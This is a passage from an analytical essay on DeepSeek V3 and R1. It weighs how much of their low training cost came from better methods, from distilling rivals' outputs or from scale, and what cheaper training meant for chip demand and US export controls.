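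The two rates can differ in either direction. Some advantages make catch-up faster. A company that is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and may be able to train on a stronger model's outputs. As Epoch AI notes, training on such outputs lets a small run match an existing model but doesn't let the largest runs go beyond it. On the other hand, extra compute may bring diminishing gains at the frontier, which would make better methods the main way forward and each improvement in them worth more.

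Better methods appear to have mattered less in large training runs than V3's savings would imply. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most of the advance at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the models it covers. Improvements shared by all developers added a factor of 7.5. Better methods had their largest effect on smaller, cheaper models such as V3.

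Ho, Denain and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much difference V3's saving would make in a frontier run. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 a year. Suppose a company with the most compute in the world had been using Meta's methods and switched to ones 11.5 times as efficient. Its next model would gain

$$k \ln 11.5 = 0.168 \times 2.44 \approx 0.41$$

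That is about 40% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or nine months of ordinary progress at the frontier. It would be a noticeable jump, but the estimate assumes that the whole saving carries over to much larger runs and that the company had none of these methods already. If OpenAI and Anthropic were already ahead of DeepSeek in efficiency, they had much less to gain from V3.

### Does "on trend" mean that little slack was left?

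Amodei's argument shows at most that V3 was no surprise. If training costs were already falling quickly, one should have expected a cheap model in December 2024, and its release gives little reason to raise earlier estimates of algorithmic slack.

But those earlier estimates should already have been high. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls 10x a year. A company that finishes a large training run today could then get the same result a year from now with a tenth of the compute. If the better methods would already work on today's chips, today's run could have used a tenth of the compute or less, with methods nobody had yet found. At 3x a year, the improvement found after one year would be 3x. A fast trend is therefore evidence of a lot of room for improvement, and a company that stays on trend is using up room that already existed.

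These factors are somewhat too high, because some of the improvements could not have been made a year earlier. Meta, for example, used Llama 2 to help decide which web pages to include in Llama 3's training text, which nobody could have done before Llama 2 existed. The same is true of gains from copying stronger models and of methods that help only in larger runs. The faster estimates of catch-up probably include many such gains, so 60x a year doesn't mean that frontier training could already have been 60 times more efficient.

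The trend also shows how quickly companies have been using up the slack. At 10x a year, methods improve by about 1.2x a month, so even a hundredfold improvement takes two years and produces no sudden jump. A jump would require someone to find several years' worth of improvements in a few months and then use them in the largest runs. V3 can look like such a jump compared with Llama 3.1 405B, because its saving represents more than two years of progress at the 3x rate. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it looks like less than a year of ordinary progress.

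## How much did DeepSeek gain by learning from other laboratories?

Some of V3's saving over older models may have come from learning from other companies' models, but a comparison with those older models attributes all of it to better methods and data. Any saving that came from other companies' models is weak evidence about how few resources anyone would have needed to reach the same ability first.

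DistilBERT, an early small language model trained to imitate Google's larger model BERT, illustrates the problem. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the training compute. But someone starting from nothing would have had to train BERT first and then DistilBERT, using about 103% of BERT's training compute.

If V3 and R1 depended on text from GPT-4o and o1, the leading laboratories could not have made the same saving at the frontier, because they had no stronger model to copy. They can train on text from their own earlier models, but they have to pay to develop those models first.

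### What a follower can copy

A company can train on the outputs of a rival's model. It can also reconstruct the rival's methods from papers, rumours and new employees, or learn from a release that something is possible and work on it.

Training on another model's outputs is the only way of learning from other laboratories that directly cuts the compute used in the final training run. Reconstructing a method, or knowing that one exists, mainly saves research effort. Once a company has the method, using it takes the same compute whoever invented it. A borrowed method therefore still shows that slack existed, but the laboratory it came from may have already used up that slack.

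In April 2026, Epoch AI assessed how far each kind of copying could help a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Its example for copying methods was AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training procedure. Within seven months, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

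Laboratories can also move faster when they know a result is possible. Several released reasoning models within months of o1, and a writer at Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic result in about two weeks. DeepSeek took four months from o1's announcement to R1's release. But knowing that o1 worked doesn't explain why R1's own training run was so cheap, because OpenAI could in principle have done an equally cheap run once it had found an equally good recipe.

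Epoch AI doubted that either kind of learning could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep improving in that time. American laboratories can also learn from DeepSeek by reading its papers, and researchers move both ways between small and large laboratories.

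Training on another model's outputs looked more powerful. Epoch AI guessed that it could cut training compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold, if the copy had to keep broad abilities rather than just do well on a few tests. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Copying was only one part of its recipe, so copying reduced the tokens needed by at most sixfold. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But a cut in tokens or parameters doesn't necessarily bring an equal cut in training compute, and the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

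### Accusations and replies

In January 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to *Scientific American*. DeepSeek gave its fullest answer that September, when *Nature* published the revised R1 paper. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

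DeepSeek's base model, V3, may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3's pretraining text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek did not deliberately add AI-generated text, but some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has not published the text, so outsiders can't check how many of these answers it contained.

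The accusations became more specific in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

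| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic traced the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. They asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training examples for a reasoning model. They also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A company could use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, where its model would learn from its own attempts but still depend on a rival's model to judge them.

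The White House joined the accusers that April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also doubted whether the abilities of copied models would last as American companies got better at detecting the copying. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek and five other companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek had collected model outputs since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1. They also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it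 leaves out the true cost of that data.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reported that exchange in November, along with a disagreement about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official familiar with the talks said Washington thought it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

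### Which of this concerns V3 and R1?

Most of the detailed evidence concerns later models. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude and did not connect them to V3 or R1. The agencies did make that connection, but their list of the models DeepSeek copied doesn't fit it well, because at least eight of the twelve came out after R1. These include Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Gemini 2.5 (March) and GPT-5 (August).

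None of those could have helped train the December 2024 version of V3 or the January 2025 version of R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under the same names. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out early enough for DeepSeek to have used them. But the agencies didn't say how much DeepSeek took from each model. The specific abilities they list for DeepSeek include legal work, writing and question answering, but not mathematics, where R1 gained most.

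The Reuters investigation shows that others in China were using o1's outputs before R1 came out. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek could have done the same, but the Shanghai work isn't evidence that it did.

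The scale of DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude is also weak evidence of how much it gained. If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax, then the 150,000 exchanges yielded about 1.5 billion tokens. That is about 0.01% of V3's pretraining text, but more than a third of the roughly 4 billion tokens in the examples DeepSeek used to teach small models to reason like R1. A collection of that size could matter substantially in the second stage of training, where the *s1* experiment got a large gain from only 1,000 worked solutions.

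It would also have been cheap, since 4 billion tokens from o1 at OpenAI's list price of $60 per million would have cost $240,000. Even if the agencies are right that DeepSeek left such a bill out of V3's $5.6 million, including it would hardly change the total. What OpenAI spent to build o1 would be a much larger omission.

### What copying can't explain

The savings from V3's design don't depend on another company's outputs. Its mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic whatever text the model is trained on, and the savings were large in the Ant Group experiments even when models with and without a mixture of experts were trained on the same data.

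The strongest evidence against copying in R1's case is R1-Zero, which got nearly all of the mathematics gain by attempting problems and having a program check the answers. DeepSeek's description of the later stages also suggests that other laboratories' models contributed little, because DeepSeek used its own models for the supporting work. V3 and human annotators cleaned up R1-Zero's outputs, V3 judged some of the answers that a simple program couldn't check, and an earlier model, V2.5, wrote candidate tests for the programming problems.

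This is the company's own account, but it fits the results. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%, while every small model DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored below R1. A model trained on another model's outputs can match it, especially if the new model is large, but that would be unusual. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it.

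The best control is Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. After DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, it scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The gain can't have come from o1's outputs, though it could have come from answers by older models such as GPT-4. The score is also far below R1's 75% on the same test, so the experiment can't show how well R1 would have done if its base model had been trained on less output from other labs' models.

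Other groups have also reproduced parts of the method, and the trained models that Yue and colleagues studied improved without o1's worked solutions.

Any copying therefore most plausibly happened through V3's base model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that this model may have earned rewards early on partly because it had read other models' answers on the web. DeepSeek writes that the base model had seen a significant amount of worked reasoning.

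Even so, V3's ability at mathematics can't have come only from imitating GPT-4o's typical answers, because the base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any reasoning training, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. Any company that crawled the web in 2024 would also have picked up AI-written text, so DeepSeek's rivals could have had this kind of help without using fraudulent accounts or even deciding to copy anyone.

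Epoch AI mentions attempts to infer whose outputs a model was trained on from the words and phrases it overuses. These seem to show DeepSeek switching from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but Epoch AI wasn't sure how much weight to give them. Other companies may also have trained on rivals' outputs. Epoch AI had heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have trained on DeepSeek's.

### How much slack would be left?

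Suppose that copying outputs cut the training compute DeepSeek needed by a factor $c$. If this saving multiplies with the others, then

$$\text{saving from DeepSeek's methods and own data} = \frac{\text{apparent saving}}{c}$$

The values of $c$ below are illustrations, not estimates. The Llama and o1 columns compare FLOP. The Sonnet column compares dollars, assuming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million and allowing a factor of 2 for V3's lower quality.

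| Assumed saving from copying | Left of V3's saving over Llama 3.1 405B | Left of R1's saving over o1 | Left of V3's saving over Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5x | 10x | 2.7x |
| 2x | 5.8x | 5x | 1.3x |
| 3x | 3.8x | 3.3x | 0.9x |
| 5x | 2.3x | 2x | 0.5x |

Even if copying contributed a lot, V3 is still more efficient than Meta's model. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so the effect on a frontier run shrinks more slowly than the multiplier. The gain a company could get by switching from Meta's methods would fall from nine months of frontier progress to about five with $c = 3$, and to about three with $c = 5$.

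The comparison with Sonnet is much more fragile. If copying saved DeepSeek a factor of 3, its own methods were slightly less efficient than the ones Anthropic had used most of a year earlier. V3 would then provide no evidence of efficiency gains that Anthropic had missed.

A factor of 5 looks too high for V3, though. If the mixture of experts accounted for about 7x of the saving over Llama 3.1 405B, only 1.6x remains for everything else, including copied text. The true remainder is somewhat larger because V3 was also the better model. Steven Byrnes's lower estimate of 2x to 3x for mixture of experts leaves 4x to 6x, but that also includes the gains from better filtering of web pages, a larger share of mathematics and code, and the other changes to training. Epoch AI's several-fold guess is for companies that deliberately train on a stronger model's outputs, and stray answers in a web crawl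 should help less.

Copying should count in $c$ only to the extent that DeepSeek's model did more of it than the comparison model. Llama 3's training text ended in 2023, when the web held fewer AI-written answers, so V3 probably got more accidental help from them than Llama 3 did. It is harder to compare V3 with Sonnet or o1 in this respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published their training text either.

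## Do such savings depend on large amounts of computing power?

A saving can depend on computing power in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. The method behind it may help mainly in large training runs, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement. Or the method may be hard to find without a lot of compute, because researchers need many experiments, or a few very large ones, to see that it works.

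| | Modest experiments are enough to find it | Only very large experiments reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off at any scale | Someone could have found it earlier, on far fewer chips | Early scaling helped to find it, and small developers can then use it |
| Pays off mainly in large runs | Someone can find it early, and its value grows as runs grow | Early scaling produced the saving |

If finding DeepSeek's methods took huge experiments, and the methods saved compute only in large runs, the savings would not have existed without the industry's spending on compute. If neither is true, anyone with a small cluster could have found and used the methods, and large runs did not contribute to the savings.

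### A multiplier that grows

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Multiplying the separate gains together predicts 21.7x, but all the changes combined gave only 7.9x, so many of them must overlap. Published estimates for mixture of experts (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x) raise the total to about 76x, which leaves a gap of about 290x.

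Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest in how methods behave as runs get larger. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. For each, they fitted the loss $L$ to the training compute $C$, taking 1.9 as the part of the loss that no model can remove:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for an early-style transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute $C$:

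$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C} \propto C^{\,0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{0.33}$$

The transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, from about 6x at $10^{15}$ FLOP to about 1,300x at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the paper's figure for a typical 2023 budget. Later changes to the transformer barely altered the scaling exponent, which is 0.093 for a modern version.

The paper splits the 1,300x into 352x from replacing the LSTM and 3.7x from the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. All other changes contribute another 2.6x, for a total of 3,360x. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared by logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress that the paper could reconstruct ($\ln 1309 / \ln 3360$).

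The exact total is not very reliable. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses for each token, and Epoch AI notes that the result extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude of compute. The total would range from 485x to 35,860x if the gap between the two exponents varied by 25% in either direction, though the same two changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, which may make the LSTM look worse than it is.

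Many people still quote larger figures from the paper's first version. Epoch AI gives a total of over 20,000x, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives 21,400x. The November 2026 version gives 3,360x. Part of the difference is that the older total extends to about $10^{23}$ FLOP, which adds a factor of two or three under the current fits. Forethought also quotes an earlier and narrower test of overlap, in which changes that should have combined to give 3.5x gave 1.3x.

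The two big changes don't explain why V3 needed less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, because both models are transformers and Meta also used the 2022 correction. The change that matters for that comparison is mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They assumed a 2x gain at every scale. Forethought thinks this is a mistake, citing the 7x gain that Tian and colleagues found at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another estimate of 20x at $10^{20}$. The two estimates differ in size, but in both the gain rises with compute. V3's largest saving therefore probably depended on scale too.

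### Better data may work the other way

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments on training text, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12x saving in compute and the newest recipe gave 3.7x.

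Those gains appeared in tiny runs, so they didn't need scale, and they may shrink as runs get larger. Dwarkesh Patel and Han suggest that a small model has too little capacity to use any on poor text, while a large one has room for almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it many times. Forethought mentions a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If DeepSeek's advantage in training text came from careful filtering, the same care might save less in a run a hundred times larger. These results don't settle whether the savings would also shrink if the advantage came from adding more mathematics and code.

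### What small tests miss

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested whether the savings from individual methods depend on scale. They estimated each method's compute multiplier from earlier papers. They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time, and measured how much sooner each reached the loss of an unmodified model. A multiplier below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

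| Method | Class | From earlier papers | 50M model | 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Compute-dependent | 20–50x | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Compute-dependent | 7–11x | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token consults only some earlier tokens) | Compute-dependent | 4.8–7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention (all heads share keys and values) | Compute-dependent | 1x, but much faster to run | 0.67x | 0.93x |
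| Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding position) | Compute-independent | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalization (keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range) | Compute-independent | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| FlashAttention (moves less data around the chip) | Compute-independent | 1x, but 2–4x faster | 1.06x | 1.00x |

A laboratory with few chips risks rejecting methods that do harm only in small models, as someone who had only the 50-million-parameter model would have rejected sparse attention and multi-query attention. But the experiments stopped before either method clearly helped, so they show only that the harm disappeared at larger scale. The results are also not quite consistent, because both methods finished the larger test with a slightly lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the paper's own definition should give a multiplier of at least 1.

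Even the methods classed as compute-independent helped less in the larger model, where their combined gain was 1.8x, compared with 3.5x in the smaller one. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that the gains from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model as fast as possible were also slightly larger in smaller models. Some of the winning techniques probably work at only one size. Small tests can therefore overstate a method's benefit as well as understate it.

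The Chicago team could not test mixture of experts, the method that matters most for V3, because it was too large. Their lower figure, 7x, comes from an earlier experiment. Their upper figure, 11x, is the ratio of Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours to V3's, so it can't help explain V3's saving.

Josephson (2025), a member of the team, drew the strong conclusion from this work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that DeepSeek's most effective methods were compute-dependent and that the largest advances of the past had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few groups can do frontier-sized runs. Josephson replied that what leading laboratories now call a small experiment may use hundreds of H100s, more than most researchers ever have. Experiments of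 that size probably give enough signal to identify the methods that will prove useful later.

The history of the transformer supports Davidson. By Barnett's count, all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took a total of $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. The smaller of the paper's two main models used $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it already needed about 20 times less compute than the best rival. The transformer is the most scale-dependent improvement on record, yet its advantage was obvious in a training run about a million times smaller than V3's.

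Tian and colleagues applied the approach Davidson describes to mixture of experts. They predicted the 7x gain from small runs, then trained the two models that confirmed it. By the $6ND$ rule, training those models took about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 1% of V3's compute. Tian and colleagues also found that the best size for each expert doesn't depend on the compute budget, so a developer can choose it using little compute.

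Larger runs can still make a method easier to find. Forethought imagines a world that had never discovered the transformer. At the scale of 2026 runs, even a clumsy version would beat the LSTM by perhaps 100x instead of 1,000x, and nobody could overlook it. At small scale, a clumsy version might lose to a carefully tuned LSTM and be abandoned. On this view, early scaling isn't strictly necessary for finding such methods, but it reduces the skill and luck required. A method that gives 3x today may also give far more if nobody finds it until runs have grown.

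### The cost of finding DeepSeek's methods

Barnett measured the other kind of dependence by adding up the compute in the published experiments behind 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or V3. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. About half could also have been tested on eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no total compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and require only a brief test. Some of those tests still used a lot of hardware, including one of a method for splitting a model across chips, which ran on the equivalent of about 1,500 A100s.

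The cheap half includes few of the methods that set V3 apart.

| Method in V3 | Compute in published experiments (FLOP) | Where it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | At small scale too, but more in larger runs |
| Load balancing by bias | $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ | Any mixture of experts; no measurements across scales |
| Latent attention | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ | Mostly in running the model, with long texts or many users |
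| Multi-token prediction | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ at Meta, then $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ at DeepSeek | Helped a 229-billion-parameter model at programming |
| 8-bit arithmetic | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{23}$, all by others | Any run limited by arithmetic |
| Overlapping computation and traffic (the 2023 forerunner of DualPipe) | Almost none, on about 16 A100s | Only when a model is spread over many chips |

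Barnett credits five innovations to DeepSeek, including a test of training a model to fill in gaps in text. All five exceed the GPT-2 limit, and together they took about $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 16% of V3's pretraining compute. At the average speed of V3's chips, that is about 440,000 GPU-hours.

These figures cover the computing power used for work that DeepSeek and others published. Barnett notes that they omit failed experiments, earlier work that each innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. For example, the load-balancing figure leaves out DeepSeek's later test on a much larger model. But researchers who had to economise could probably have reached the same conclusions with less computing power.

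The table shows how long groups of different sizes would need if unpublished experiments took ten times as much compute as the published ones and the groups' chips worked as fast as V3's.

| H800s or H100s | Published experiments only | With ten times as much unpublished work | Training V3 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 years | 69 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 6 months | 5.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 7 months | 4 months |

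An academic group with eight chips could have found the load-balancing method and perhaps versions of some others that need less computing power, but not all of them. A company with about a thousand chips could have found them all within a year and then trained V3. That many chips would cost perhaps $18 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour, which is a large investment but far below what the leading American companies had. Experiments are usually less efficient than a long training run, so the real times would be longer, and the company would also need people who could choose the right experiments.

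V3's main saving, from mixture of experts, therefore belongs mostly in the bottom left of the first table. The saving grows with scale, but modest experiments were enough to find it. V3 can't show whether there are other methods that look useless below $10^{25}$ FLOP but work above it, because DeepSeek had no way to look for them.

R1 is a less clear case. *DeepSeek-R1* describes first attempts that failed on two small models, and a company with only those models might have given up. Forethought expects this kind of training to depend at least somewhat on scale, but knows of no clean measurement. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the compute has to go into pretraining a strong base model rather than searching for the method.

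### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

If a thousand chips were enough, it is odd that companies with many times more hadn't already released an open model as efficient as V3. One explanation is that researchers try harder to be efficient when chips are scarce. Barnett thinks it plausible that researchers with limited compute would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and turn to methods that need less compute. Zhao and colleagues similarly present V3 as evidence that designing software and hardware together can help smaller teams compete.

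Amodei rejected this explanation. He wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies, and that export controls "were not the main factor causing them to 'innovate'". He cited the unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He was also defending the export controls, which would look worse if they had made a Chinese rival more inventive. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a remark that Sanderson and colleagues quote that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

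Liang's complaint shows that the chip shortage hurt DeepSeek. With more chips, it could have run more experiments and might have found more savings. Its methods for reducing traffic between chips are the clearest response to the shortage, but they only made up for a handicap and don't lower the FLOP a model needs.

The origins of V3's other methods also support Amodei's view. Of the 12 innovations in Barnett's list that V3 took from elsewhere, nine came from companies and seven came wholly or partly from the United States. Researchers at Google, which had plenty of chips, brought mixture of experts to large language models. Rich companies also have a reason to look for efficiency, because they can spend whatever they save on a better model.

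A shortage of computing power probably had more effect on who used the methods than on who invented them. Meta had enough computing power to choose the safer dense model, Llama 3.1 405B. Training that model on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, at the speed they ran, would have taken about 21 months, which was too long for DeepSeek to make the same choice.

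## Did cheaper training make chips matter less?

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China's DeepSeek*, put the loss at $589 billion, a stock market record. ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, also fell sharply. Microsoft and Meta, which buy chips, fell less at the opening, and Meta ended the day higher. For two years, investors had bet that better AI would require more and more of Nvidia's most advanced chips. DeepSeek seemed to have matched the best models with fewer and weaker chips, so many investors concluded that buyers would soon need fewer.

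DeepSeek had published the cost figure behind that conclusion a month earlier, with V3 in December. Allen directs an AI centre at CSIS, a research institute in Washington. His April 2025 testimony to Congress, *DeepSeek*, attributes the fall in share prices to media coverage that he thought was out of proportion to the technical achievement. R1 let users of a free product watch a model reason, which was new to them, and it came from China.

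According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day. That recovered a little under half of the loss. Amodei called the fall "baffling" and thought R1 was clearly not bad news for Nvidia.

### When efficiency raises spending

A method that does the same work with fewer chips reduces the demand for chips only if people don't start asking for much more work. Suppose a better method cuts the computing needed for each task to a quarter, and the price of a task falls just as far. The price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, measures how strongly use responds to price. If it is constant, a method with multiplier $m$ raises the number of tasks by a factor of $m^{\varepsilon}$, while each task needs only $1/m$ as much computing:

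$$\frac{\text{computing after}}{\text{computing before}} = \frac{m^{\varepsilon}}{m} = m^{\varepsilon-1}$$

| Elasticity | Tasks after prices fall to a quarter | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | half as many |
| 1 | 4 times as many | the same number |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | twice as many |

When the elasticity of demand is above one, greater efficiency raises total use. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the nineteenth century. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked it after R1's release.

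Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but doubted the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that extra use cancels only part of the savings from greater efficiency. Drivers of more fuel-efficient cars, for example, mostly just spend less on fuel. But using water more efficiently has often raised consumption.

No general law settles this question for AI, so Epoch AI looked at the history of computing. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold. Spending on computers still grew from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but then the share declined. Epoch AI thinks the market probably became saturated, since someone who already has a smartphone has little use for a second.

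More efficient AI could reduce spending on chips if AI remains a chatbot that nearly everyone already has. Epoch AI instead expected AI to become able to do most remote work. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on hardware could grow a hundredfold if AI could replace workers. The effect of efficiency on chip spending therefore depends mostly on what AI will be able to do, and DeepSeek's costs provide little evidence about that.

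The same question comes up when a company decides how large a model to train. On Amodei's hypothetical curve, $100 million buys a model that solves 60% of a set of tasks, and $1 billion buys one that solves 80%. A method ten times as efficient raises these figures to 80% and 100%. The extra $900 million buys 20 percentage points in either case, so the new method makes the larger run more attractive only if the last 20 points are worth more than the 20 before them. Amodei thinks they are, and he expected companies to spend any savings on smarter models and then keep raising their budgets. Someone who thinks today's models are good enough for most purposes should expect budgets to shrink.

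### What companies spent afterwards

When the shares fell, Meta and Microsoft had each committed to at least $65 billion of capital spending in 2025, most of it on AI infrastructure. By October 2026, Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion that year, and Microsoft $170 billion. These forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which also totals capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The first two rows of the table follow from the growth rates it reports.

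| Period | Combined capital spending of the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2024, whole year | about $250 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | about $114 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion |
| 2026, whole year, as forecast in October | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent almost twice as much in the third quarter of 2025 as in an average quarter of 2024. Their spending for 2026 should be nearly three times the 2024 total. Some of this money goes to buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses, but most of the growth comes from AI. Supply shortages held spending back. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

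The investors who expected cheaper training to reduce chip buying were wrong about the next two years, but the growth in spending doesn't prove that efficiency caused it. If efficiency had been the only cause, spending growth of about 1.7x a year would imply an elasticity of about 1.5 with methods improving 3x a year, or 1.2 with methods improving 10x a year. But companies were also responding to new uses for AI, to competitors and to investors willing to pay for the expansion. Nobody has separated these effects from that of efficiency, and the elasticity could be below one once they are accounted for.

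R1 gave companies a reason to buy more chips. It generated more than ten times as much text per contest problem as GPT-4o, so a model that was cheap to train could still need a lot of hardware to run.

Chip shares fell sharply again in autumn 2026, when the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). This time, investors were not reacting to a cheaper way of training models. Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026) reported in October that the five largest technology companies could no longer cover their spending from what their operations earned. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory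 would slow the building of data centres.

In January 2025, investors feared that companies would need fewer chips than expected. In late 2026, they feared that companies had paid too much for the chips they bought. The drop in chip demand that investors first feared could still happen. If customers turn out not to want much more AI at current prices, spending will fall, and further efficiency gains will make it fall faster.

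### Had the export controls failed?

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to Rai and Purnell, the controls were meant to prevent the kind of breakthrough DeepSeek seemed to have made, so many people concluded that they were futile. Some critics argued that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* quotes the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, who told a congressional hearing that a technological cold war helps nobody because "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better".

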